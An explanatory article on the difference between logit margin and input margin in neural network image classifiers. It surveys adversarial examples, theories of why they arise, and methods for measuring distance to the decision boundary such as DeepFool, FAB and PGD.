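# Distance to the decision boundary and logit margin in neural networks

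## What are the logit margin and the input margin?

A margin measures how far a classifier is from changing its decision about a particular input. For a neural network that recognizes images, the logit margin is measured at the output and is the difference between the winning class's score and the next highest score. The input margin is measured at the input and is the size of the smallest change to the image that would make another class win.

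Researchers often call both the logit margin and the input margin "the margin". *Neural Expansion* (2026) uses the word for the gap between scores, while Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use it for the distance in the input space and call the gap between scores the "logit margin". Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that "despite similar naming, the two are very different". The difference matters because an accurate network can give the right class a much higher score than any other and still misclassify the image after a change that no person would notice.

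### From an image to a set of scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier with $K$ classes is a function $f$ that takes such a list, $x$, and returns $K$ raw scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit.

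Most networks then convert the logits into something that looks like a set of probabilities, using the softmax function:

$$\text{softmax}(f(x))_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to one, and people commonly read the largest as the network's confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Yayla and Kumar (2026) conclude in *MCEL* that "absolute logit magnitudes have no intrinsic meaning in softmax-based classifiers".

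The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie and the prediction changes. Elsayed and colleagues define a boundary for each pair of classes $i$ and $j$ as the set where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. The prediction changes only on the part of that set where both classes score higher than all the others.

### How large is a change to an image?

A distance to the boundary needs a ruler, and for lists of numbers there are several. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its $\ell_p$ norm is

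$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, the $\ell_p$ norm is ordinary straight-line length. As $p$ grows, the entry largest in absolute value contributes more of the total. The limit is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest absolute change to any single value.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so every image becomes a point in a box whose sides run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm therefore lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This radius is common for CIFAR-10, but Ding and colleagues call the usual choice of radius arbitrary and point to work showing that some common settings allow changes people can see.

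An input margin means very little without a stated norm, because the choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is larger. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.031 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74. Switching a single colour value from 0 to 1 produces a change with norm 1 in both. The second change is therefore smaller than the first in $\ell_2$ but about 32 times larger in $\ell_\infty$.

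### The two definitions

Let $y$ be the true class of $x$. The logit margin is

$$\phi(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

The logit margin is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero when the true class ties for the highest logit. Without a label, one can use the predicted class in place of $y$, as Yayla and Kumar do. This version is never negative, so its sign doesn't indicate whether the prediction is wrong, but the two versions are equal on correctly classified inputs.

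For a correctly classified input, the input margin is the size of the smallest change that brings the logit margin to zero:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi(x + \delta) = 0$$

*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) defines the two margins this way. Other papers' definitions differ in details that occasionally matter. Ding and colleagues require $\phi(x+\delta) \le 0$, which gives a misclassified input a margin of zero because it is already wrong without any change. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) also requires $x + \delta$ to be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. This can increase the distance but never reduce it, because it rules out boundary points with impossible pixel values.

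The two margins have different units: the logit margin is a difference of scores, on a scale set by the network's last layer, and the input margin is an amount of pixel change. The logit margin is also much easier to compute, which makes it tempting to use in place of the input margin. Running the network once on $x$ gives $\phi(x)$ exactly, whereas $d(x)$ requires a search over every direction in which the image could change, a problem that Croce and Hein describe as NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers.

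An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) write it as $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a change crafted to give $x + \delta$ a different predicted label from $x$. Robust accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose input margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 50 of those 90 have $\ell_\infty$ input margins above 8/255, its accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 50%.

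### The linear case, where the margins agree

For one family of classifiers the search for $d(x)$ has an exact answer on paper. A linear classifier computes each score as $f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $w_j$ holds one weight per pixel value and $b_j$ is a constant. Take a correctly classified $x$ and a single rival class $j$. Adding $\delta$ to the image changes the gap $f_y - f_j$ by $(w_y - w_j)\cdot\delta$, and this is true wherever $x$ lies. To reach a tie, the change has to cancel the gap:

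$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot\delta = -\big(f_y(x) - f_j(x)\big)$$

Hölder's inequality limits how small such a $\delta$ can be, because it bounds the effect of a change of a given size: $|a \cdot \delta| \le \|a\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual norm of $\ell_p$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values. If every pixel value may move by up to $\varepsilon$, the gap narrows most when each one moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that narrows it, so the total effect is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

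So no change smaller than $(f_y - f_j)/\|w_y - w_j\|_q$ can produce a tie with class $j$, and a change of exactly that size does. In $\ell_2$ it is a step perpendicular to the boundary. The prediction changes as soon as any rival catches up, which gives

$$d(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_q}$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, and Elsayed and colleagues give versions of this formula. The formula does not require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

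A toy classifier with two classes and two-pixel images illustrates the formula. Let $f_1(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$ and $f_2(x) = -x_1 - x_2 + 1$, so the gap is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 2$. The weight difference is $(3, 4)$, with an $\ell_2$ norm of 5 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 7. Take two inputs that belong to class 1.

At $(0.6, 0.8)$ the scores are 2.6 and −0.4, so the logit margin is 3. The $\ell_2$ input margin is 3/5 = 0.6, and the nearest boundary point is $(0.24, 0.32)$. At $(0.4, 0.45)$ the scores are 1.15 and 0.15, so the logit margin is 1, and the $\ell_2$ input margin is 0.2. At every point, the logit margin is five times the $\ell_2$ input margin and seven times the $\ell_\infty$ input margin. With two classes and linear scores, the logit margin is therefore a constant multiple of the distance to the boundary.

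With three or more classes, the logit margin and the input margin of a linear classifier need not be proportional. Suppose the true class leads class A by 2 and class B by 3, and the weight differences have norms 1 and 3. The logit margin is 2, the lead over the runner-up, A. But the distance to a tie with A is 2 and the distance to a tie with B is only 1, so the nearest boundary is the one with B, the third-place class. The two margins are exactly proportional if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption explicit when it relates the logit margin to a distance measured at a network's last layer.

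The constant factor in the toy example, 5 or 7, is a simple example of a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines it through the condition $\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le K\|u - v\|$ for all inputs $u$ and $v$. A linear gap reaches this factor from any starting point if the input moves in the right direction.

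Much of the field's intuition about margins comes from this setting, through the support vector machine. In its basic form, this is a linear classifier for two classes, trained to make the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point as large as possible. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the description of the boundary is redundant, because multiplying all the weights and the constant by the same positive number doesn't move it. The support vector machine removes this redundancy with the convention that the score must be at least 1 in absolute value on every training point, with equality at the nearest ones. The margin is then $1/\|w\|_2$. The toy classifier already satisfies the convention if $(0.4, 0.45)$ is the nearest training point, since the gap there is exactly 1 and the distance is 1/5. People who first met margins in this form learned that a bigger gap means a greater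 distance, which is true under the convention.

Kernel support vector machines draw a flat boundary in a transformed feature space. *Maximizing the Margin in the Input Space* notes that in the original input space the same boundary is a complex curved surface, and the distance to it has no explicit formula. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) still applies the linear intuition to deep networks, treating an input's distance from the boundary as proportional to its largest logit. This cannot be true in general, because adding 5 to every logit raises the largest one without moving any boundary. At best, it describes a tendency of some trained networks.

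### Multiplying every logit by ten

Rescaling causes the same problem for the logit margin. If we multiply both scores of the toy classifier by 10, the logit margin at $(0.6, 0.8)$ goes from 3 to 30. The input margin stays at 0.6 because the norm of the weight difference also grows tenfold, from 5 to 50.

| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Softmax probability of class 1 | Input margin ($\ell_2$) |
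|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 57% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 30 | short of 100% by about one part in ten trillion | 0.6 |

This holds for any classifier, linear or not, because $10\phi$ is zero at exactly the inputs where $\phi$ is zero. Croce and Hein state that multiplying the logits by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes neither the decisions nor the adversarial examples. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) describes the effect of scaling by splitting the centred logits into a direction and a length. The direction determines the order of the classes, and the length determines how concentrated the softmax probabilities are. If the direction favours a wrong class, increasing the length only makes the network more confident in its mistake. Dashtbani and colleagues use scaling as a defence, multiplying the logits by random factors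 so that an attacker receives false confidence scores while the predicted label stays the same.

A raw logit margin of 30 is therefore no evidence that an input is far from the decision boundary, and comparing raw logit margins between two networks does not show which network's boundary is further from the data. Within a single network, all inputs share one scale, so rescaling cannot change the order of their logit margins. Whether that order matches the order of their input margins has to be tested empirically, and Xu and colleagues caution that a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger distance.

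The scale of the logits can be canceled using the logits alone. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) uses a loss function for attacks that divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 2 and −1, the ratio is 3/6, and it stays at one half after any rescaling or shift. But the ratio is not a distance, because it contains nothing measured in pixels. The linear formula gives a distance because its denominator is the rate at which the logit margin shrinks as the image changes. Theorists who divide logit margins by the size of a network's weights aim for a similar correction. The rate is constant in a linear classifier but varies between inputs in a deep network, where it can be very high right next to an image that the network classifies with near certainty.

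## How can a confidently classified input lie next to the decision boundary?

The distance from an input to the decision boundary depends on how large the logit margin is and on how fast it falls as the input changes in the worst direction. The margin at the input does not measure this rate, so an input with a large margin can still lie close to the boundary if the margin falls quickly.

This relation has an exact form. Draw the straight line from $x$ to the nearest boundary point. Along it the logit margin falls from $\phi(x)$ to zero over a distance $d(x)$, so

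$$d(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\text{average rate of fall along the shortest path}}$$

An input with a logit margin of 10 is 10 units from the decision boundary if the margin falls by an average of 1 per unit of distance towards it, but only 0.01 units away if the margin falls by 1,000 per unit.

### The first-order estimate

Nobody knows the shortest path in advance, but the slope at $x$ itself is cheap to compute. The gradient $\nabla\phi(x)$ lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the logit margin changes as that value increases. For a small change $\delta$,

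$$\phi(x+\delta) \approx \phi(x) + \nabla\phi(x)\cdot\delta$$

As for the linear classifier, Hölder's inequality then gives the approximate size of the smallest change that brings the margin to zero:

$$d(x) \approx \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\nabla\phi(x)\|_q}$$

With more than two classes, one computes the estimate for each rival class and keeps the smallest, as in the linear formula. Rescaling the logits doesn't change this estimate, because the gradient scales by the same factor as the margin.

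Suppose a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, is classified with a logit margin of 10. Softmax then gives the winning class a probability above 99.9%. Suppose also that every entry of the margin's gradient with respect to the pixel values is 0.5 in size, some positive and some negative. At that rate, moving one pixel value across its entire range from 0 to 1 could reduce the margin by only a twentieth.

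In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the estimated distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, which is $3{,}072 \times 0.5 = 1{,}536$. The distance is therefore $10/1{,}536 \approx 0.0065$, so an image that the network classifies with near certainty is only about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value away from a tie. Changing one pixel value by this amount lowers the margin by only about 0.003, but 3,072 such changes lower it by 10. In $\ell_2$, the gradient's norm is $0.5\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 27.7$, and the estimated distance is about 0.36.

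### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

In the worst direction, all 3,072 contributions lower the margin. In a random direction, about half of them raise it, so they mostly cancel. The typical slope along a random direction is the gradient's $\ell_2$ norm divided by $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, which is 0.5 here, compared with 27.7 in the worst direction. A random change therefore needs a length of about $10/0.5 = 20$ to reach the boundary, about 55 times the worst-case distance. A change of that length moves a typical pixel value by about 90 levels, which is clearly visible as heavy static.

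The difference is even larger when the perturbations are the same size. If we move every pixel value by 0.0065 but choose each sign by coin toss, the margin typically changes by 0.18. Losing the whole margin of 10 by chance would take a change 55 times the typical one, so no realistic number of random trials would produce it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this square-root factor holds with high probability, up to a constant, for linear classifiers, and also for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also considered an attacker restricted to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions out of $n$, where the distance to the boundary is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the worst-case distance. When $m$ is a hundredth of $n$, the predicted factor is 10, and they measured average factors between 10.4 and 11 on four image networks.

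A network can withstand random noise tens of times longer than its input margin, so testing it with noise gives little evidence about the worst case. But an attacker doesn't need to be able to change the input in every direction. In the worked example, combining about 31 random directions out of 3,072 would be enough to produce a change of length 3.6 that reaches the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues restricted their search to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", written faintly at various places and sizes, and still changed a network's prediction without visibly changing the photograph.

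### When the slope at the input misleads

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from $x$ to the boundary. This assumption can fail badly, for example in a classifier with a single input value and $\phi(x) = 10\tanh(50x)$, whose boundary is at $x = 0$. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

| Input $x$ (also the true distance) | Logit margin | Slope | First-order estimate |
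|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.999 | 0.09 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 9.87 | 13.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.02 | 7.62 | 210 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 393 | 0.012 |

At $x = 0.1$ the margin is almost 10 and the boundary is 0.1 away, but the estimated distance is about 110, more than a thousand times too large. The function has saturated there, meaning it is so close to its upper limit that small changes in $x$ have almost no effect. The average slope between $x$ and the boundary is 100, but nearly all of the drop happens close to the boundary. The estimate is useful only when the input is close to the boundary. It can also be too small, when the slope is steep at $x$ and flattens further along.

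So a high score with a tiny gradient is ambiguous. The boundary may be far away, or the score may be flat only in a small region around the input and fall sharply just outside it. Researchers ran into this ambiguity in some of the first attacks on neural networks.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

The systematic study of worst-case changes began as a security question, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. An attacker wants to get a malicious file past a detector by making only a small change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), simulated such an attacker against detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The simulated attacker could only add keywords, because removing content can corrupt a PDF, and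 chose them by following the gradient of the detector's score. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear support vector machine.

Neural networks seemed much more robust in the same test. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the network's score, which passed through a sigmoid, another S-shaped function. For most malicious files, the gradient was so close to zero that the search stopped after a few steps. They then added a second term to the search, which pulled each file toward known harmless ones. This gave the search a direction to follow where the score was flat, and many more files evaded the networks, so part of the apparent robustness had come from the search failing.

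Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues independently found the same weakness in image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that would make a network assign a correctly classified image to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value valid. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classify assorted photographs as "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, which happens to match the worked example above.

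On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, two networks with test errors of about 1.6% misclassified every training image after changes chosen to cause errors, which averaged about 0.06 per pixel value. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network. With noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the classification was still right about half the time.

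The errors also transferred from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images, built adversarial changes for one network, enlarged them to size 0.1 and tested them on the other. The changes caused an error rate of 43%, compared with about 3% for noise of the same size. So the steep directions can't come only from quirks of one set of training images.

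"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively explained adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of very low probability that are dense in the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Other early explanations were based on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The total change grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0065$, $m = 0.5$ and $n = 3{,}072$, the score changes by about 10, as in the worked example.

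If networks are nearly linear in their input, a single gradient should be enough for an attack. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this prediction with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the training loss. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a large change that leaves the digits readable, the method raised the error of a maxout network (a type built from linear pieces) to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Inputs on both sides of the boundary can therefore have large logit margins, as expected if the margin changes steeply between them.

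Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the logits as they moved an image along the gradient-sign direction. The curves looked piecewise linear, and wrong classes had the highest logit over long unbroken stretches, which would be unlikely if adversarial examples lay in small scattered pockets. Random noise misses adversarial examples because it rarely points in a bad direction, but almost any sufficiently large step in the right direction produces one.

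### Why does training produce steep directions?

Researchers still don't agree on an answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism" and propose a mechanism of their own. The older explanations are easier to compare by looking at the experiment behind each one.

Goodfellow and colleagues base their accumulation account on the fact that very simple models are vulnerable too. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after a fast gradient sign perturbation of 0.25. A linear classifier has no depth and no curved boundary, so neither depth nor curvature is necessary for this vulnerability.

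Accumulation over many dimensions can only be part of the explanation. The product $\varepsilon m n$ is large only if the weights don't shrink as the number of inputs grows, and training determines the weights. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network partly on adversarial examples, a simple form of adversarial training. Its error under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, even though the images had just as many pixels as before. High dimension explains how weak sensitivities to many inputs add up to a steep slope, but not why ordinary training produces sensitivities that line up with such small changes.

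Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that a network's sensitivities to small changes in an image help it classify. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the image that returns a number. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after the worst allowed change to each image. Some features may be useful but not robust, meaning that they predict the class well, but people don't see them and a slight change to the image reverses them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage the network from using these features.

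In their main test, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, changed it slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting images all look mislabelled. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified ones. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

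With wrong classes chosen at random, the network reached 63.3% accuracy. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues always replaced a class with the same wrong one, so that, for example, every picture labelled "cat" showed a dog. Accuracy was lower, at 43.7%, but this result is more convincing. In the random version, the small changes might have contained faint traces of ordinary visible features, which would have helped a little. In the second version, a network that learned the visible features would call dogs cats and fail on the real test images, so the 43.7% has to come from the small changes.

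The experiment shows that adversarial changes can carry real information about classes, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues say explicitly that adversarial examples may have other causes too. Robust and non-robust features also may not be clearly separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes non-robust features that are entangled with patterns belonging to robust ones.

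In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) measured the distance to the boundary separately in different sets of directions and compared it with where the training data contained information about the class. In an artificial dataset with 100 dimensions, only one direction distinguished the classes and the rest were noise. The median distance to the trained network's boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the search could combine all the other directions.

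The informative directions in real photographs aren't known beforehand, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues altered the data and measured how the boundary moved. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the boundary was close along low frequencies (broad variations in brightness and colour) and far along high ones (fine detail). When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained again, the pattern of distances largely swapped too, so the network's architecture cannot be the sole cause. When they instead removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, the new network's boundary moved far away along those frequencies, and accuracy on the original test images fell by about 3 percentage points.

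These interventions fit the feature account and also indicate that training puts the boundary close to the data where the data are informative and leaves it far away elsewhere. Another experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggests that usefulness isn't the only thing that affects where the boundary goes. They built a dataset that a network could separate either with a straight cut through a narrow gap or with a striped boundary that stayed about 5 units from the data. When the gap was very small, training produced the stripes. Once the gap passed a certain width, the result switched abruptly to the straight cut, even though this brought the boundary several times closer to the data. Both solutions classified the test data perfectly. They conjecture that training favours boundaries that leave points of the same class connected by straight paths.

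### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to find the steep directions inside the network. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can push many overlapping features at once. The small effects add up, as in the accumulation argument, but across internal features instead of pixels.

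Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

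Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its features. Attacks found by gradient search matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This match is weaker evidence for the role of overlap than it appears, because the predicted direction in a linear network is the gradient of the gap between two logits, which a gradient search should find whether or not the features overlap. Stronger evidence comes from attacks transferred between separately trained networks, whose success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

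Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments that best distinguish the accounts, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They reasoned that an adversarial change that alters features of the data should also affect other networks trained the same way from different random starting points, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should barely change the others' outputs. They call examples of the second kind "adversarial bugs".

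First they repeated the relabelling test and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%, broadly confirming the 2019 results. Then they designed the changes not to fool retrained copies of the network. Training on those examples gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. So there are many adversarial examples without useful features.

The mixture depends on the size of the change. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under the weakest attacks, 64% of the successful adversarial examples hardly changed the copies' outputs. This share fell to 40% at a radius of 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The input margin is the smallest change that alters the classification, so the figures for weak attacks are the most relevant. They suggest that for many images the nearest piece of boundary arose by chance in one training run, and that boundaries tied to real features lie slightly further out. This inference is tentative because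 the attack used the full radius instead of looking for the nearest boundary point, and because the measure relies on the assumption that retrained copies use the same features.

Crawford and colleagues also changed one cause without the other by using sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that can be perturbed slightly without raising the training loss much. At 3/255, this method cut the share of bugs from 40% to 16%, but the average $\ell_\infty$ change needed to alter real features stayed at 0.013, the same as in the ordinary network. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

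The evidence for one part of the feature account is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 restricted to the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust classifier. They took this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a classifier had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 altered features that the retrained copies shared, so ordinary training can produce non-robust features even from a dataset designed to exclude them.

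## How is the distance to the boundary measured, and how small is it?

Nobody can compute the input margin of a large network exactly, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.3 gives an upper bound of 0.3, and a proof that no change smaller than 0.1 alters the prediction gives a lower bound of 0.1. On large networks, attacks take much less computation than proofs, and nearly all the distances below are upper bounds from attacks.

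### Why exact computation is so expensive

If a program could decide whether every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same prediction as $x$, we could find the input margin by repeatedly halving a range of candidate distances. For example, if the prediction is constant within 0.2 but not within 0.4, the next distance to test is 0.3. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, credit Katz and Kochenderfer with showing that this decision problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This means that a counterexample is easy to check, but no known algorithm always settles the question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

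The difficulty comes from the units switching on and off. In a region where the same units stay on, the network is linear, and finding the nearest boundary point there is a routine optimization problem. But 100 units have up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns, about $10^{30}$, and image networks have far more units.

A complete verifier always reaches the right answer if it has enough time. It tries to rule out many on/off patterns of the units at once, for example by splitting the problem according to whether one unit is on and bounding the output in each half. An incomplete verifier uses only rough limits on the values each unit can take. It can prove that a radius is safe, but when it fails, the radius may still be safe. Brau and colleagues say that even these methods, which need less computation, often work only on fairly small networks. Lipschitz constants provide another kind of lower bound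 on the distance.

### A minimum-norm attack, step by step

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, is the easiest to follow because it repeatedly applies the exact distance formula for linear classifiers. Let $g_j = f_y - f_j$ be the true class's lead over rival class $j$.

1. At the current point $x^{(k)}$, which starts as the original image, compute every lead $g_j$ and its gradient.
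2. Pretend that each lead is linear. The distance to a tie with class $j$ is then $g_j / \|\nabla g_j\|_2$. Pick the rival with the smallest distance.
3. Step straight to that rival's linearized boundary:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{g_j(x^{(k)})}{\|\nabla g_j(x^{(k)})\|_2^2}\,\nabla g_j(x^{(k)})$$

4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise go back to the first step.

DeepFool usually needs about three rounds. With $C$ classes and $K$ rounds, it takes roughly $2CK$ passes through the network, or about 60 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

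DeepFool can overestimate the distance because it stops at the first point it finds on or across the boundary, and if the boundary curves, there may be a closer one. In a two-class toy problem with a lead of $1 - x_1x_2$, for example, the boundary is the curve $x_1x_2 = 1$. At the starting point $(1, 0)$ the gradient is $(0, -1)$, so DeepFool moves straight up to $(1, 1)$, which is exactly on the boundary, and reports a distance of 1. The nearest boundary point is about $(1.38, 0.72)$, at a distance of 0.818.

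Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, corrects for this. It also linearizes the boundary at the current point, but it projects both the current point and the original image onto the linearized boundary, and moves to a mixture of the two. When it crosses the real boundary, it records the distance, moves part of the way back toward the original image and carries on. A simplified version that projects only the original point shows why this helps:

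| Round | Boundary linearized at | New point | Distance from $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.000 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1.50, 0.50) | 0.707 |
| 3 | (1.50, 0.50) | (1.25, 0.75) | 0.791 |
| 4 | (1.25, 0.75) | (1.42, 0.70) | 0.815 |
| 5 | (1.42, 0.70) | (1.36, 0.73) | 0.817 |

The distances converge to the correct value, but the points in rounds 2 to 5 all fall slightly short of the curved boundary, so none of them is an adversarial example. To cross it, FAB steps slightly past the linearized boundary.

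Attacks of this kind give no indication of how far off they are. Brau and colleagues tried to supply one. They fix the gradient direction at $x$, follow it in a straight line until the prediction changes, and call the length of that line $t(x)$. They prove that for a smooth classifier, and an input close enough to the boundary,

$$\frac{t(x)}{\rho} < d(x) \le t(x)$$

where $\rho$ is a number between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2. In the toy problem $t = 1$, and with $\rho = 1.5$ the bracket runs from 0.67 to 1, which contains the true 0.818. The catch is "close enough". The width of the zone where the result holds depends on how steep and how curved the classifier is all along its boundary, which nobody can fully check for a real network. Brau and colleagues estimate the width by experiment, so in practice the lower bound is only as good as that estimate.

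### Two other ways to search

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem into a trade-off. In the form Brau and colleagues give, it minimizes

$$c\,\|\delta\| + \max\big(\phi(x+\delta),\, 0\big)$$

The second term is the logit margin until the prediction changes, and zero after that. If $c$ is too large, the search returns a change too small to alter the prediction, and if $c$ is too small, it returns one that works but is bigger than necessary. The right value differs between images, so the attack repeats the whole optimization for many values of $c$, which makes it accurate but slow.

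DDN (decoupling direction and norm) does not use $c$. At each step, it moves the input in a direction that raises the training loss, then rescales the total change to the current radius. The radius shrinks for the next step if the network misclassifies the result and grows otherwise. The search eventually moves back and forth across the boundary in ever smaller steps, and one run is enough.

### Fixed-radius attacks

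Much of the robustness literature tests a fixed radius instead of measuring the distance to the boundary. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the researcher chooses a radius $\varepsilon$ in advance. The attack takes repeated steps that raise the loss, and whenever a step goes more than $\varepsilon$ from the original input, it moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means limiting each pixel change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

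If PGD succeeds, the input margin is at most $\varepsilon$. If it fails, either the margin is larger or the search wasn't good enough. AutoAttack, the standard test, makes the second explanation less likely by running four different attacks, one of them a version of FAB, and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it covers only one radius, so an image with a margin of 9/255 and one with a margin of 30/255 both pass at 8/255.

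A list of distances contains much more information, because it gives the robust accuracy at every radius. The choice of radius can change which network looks best. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks and found that 17 moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's $\ell_2$ ranking when the radius changed.

### Which attacks come closest?

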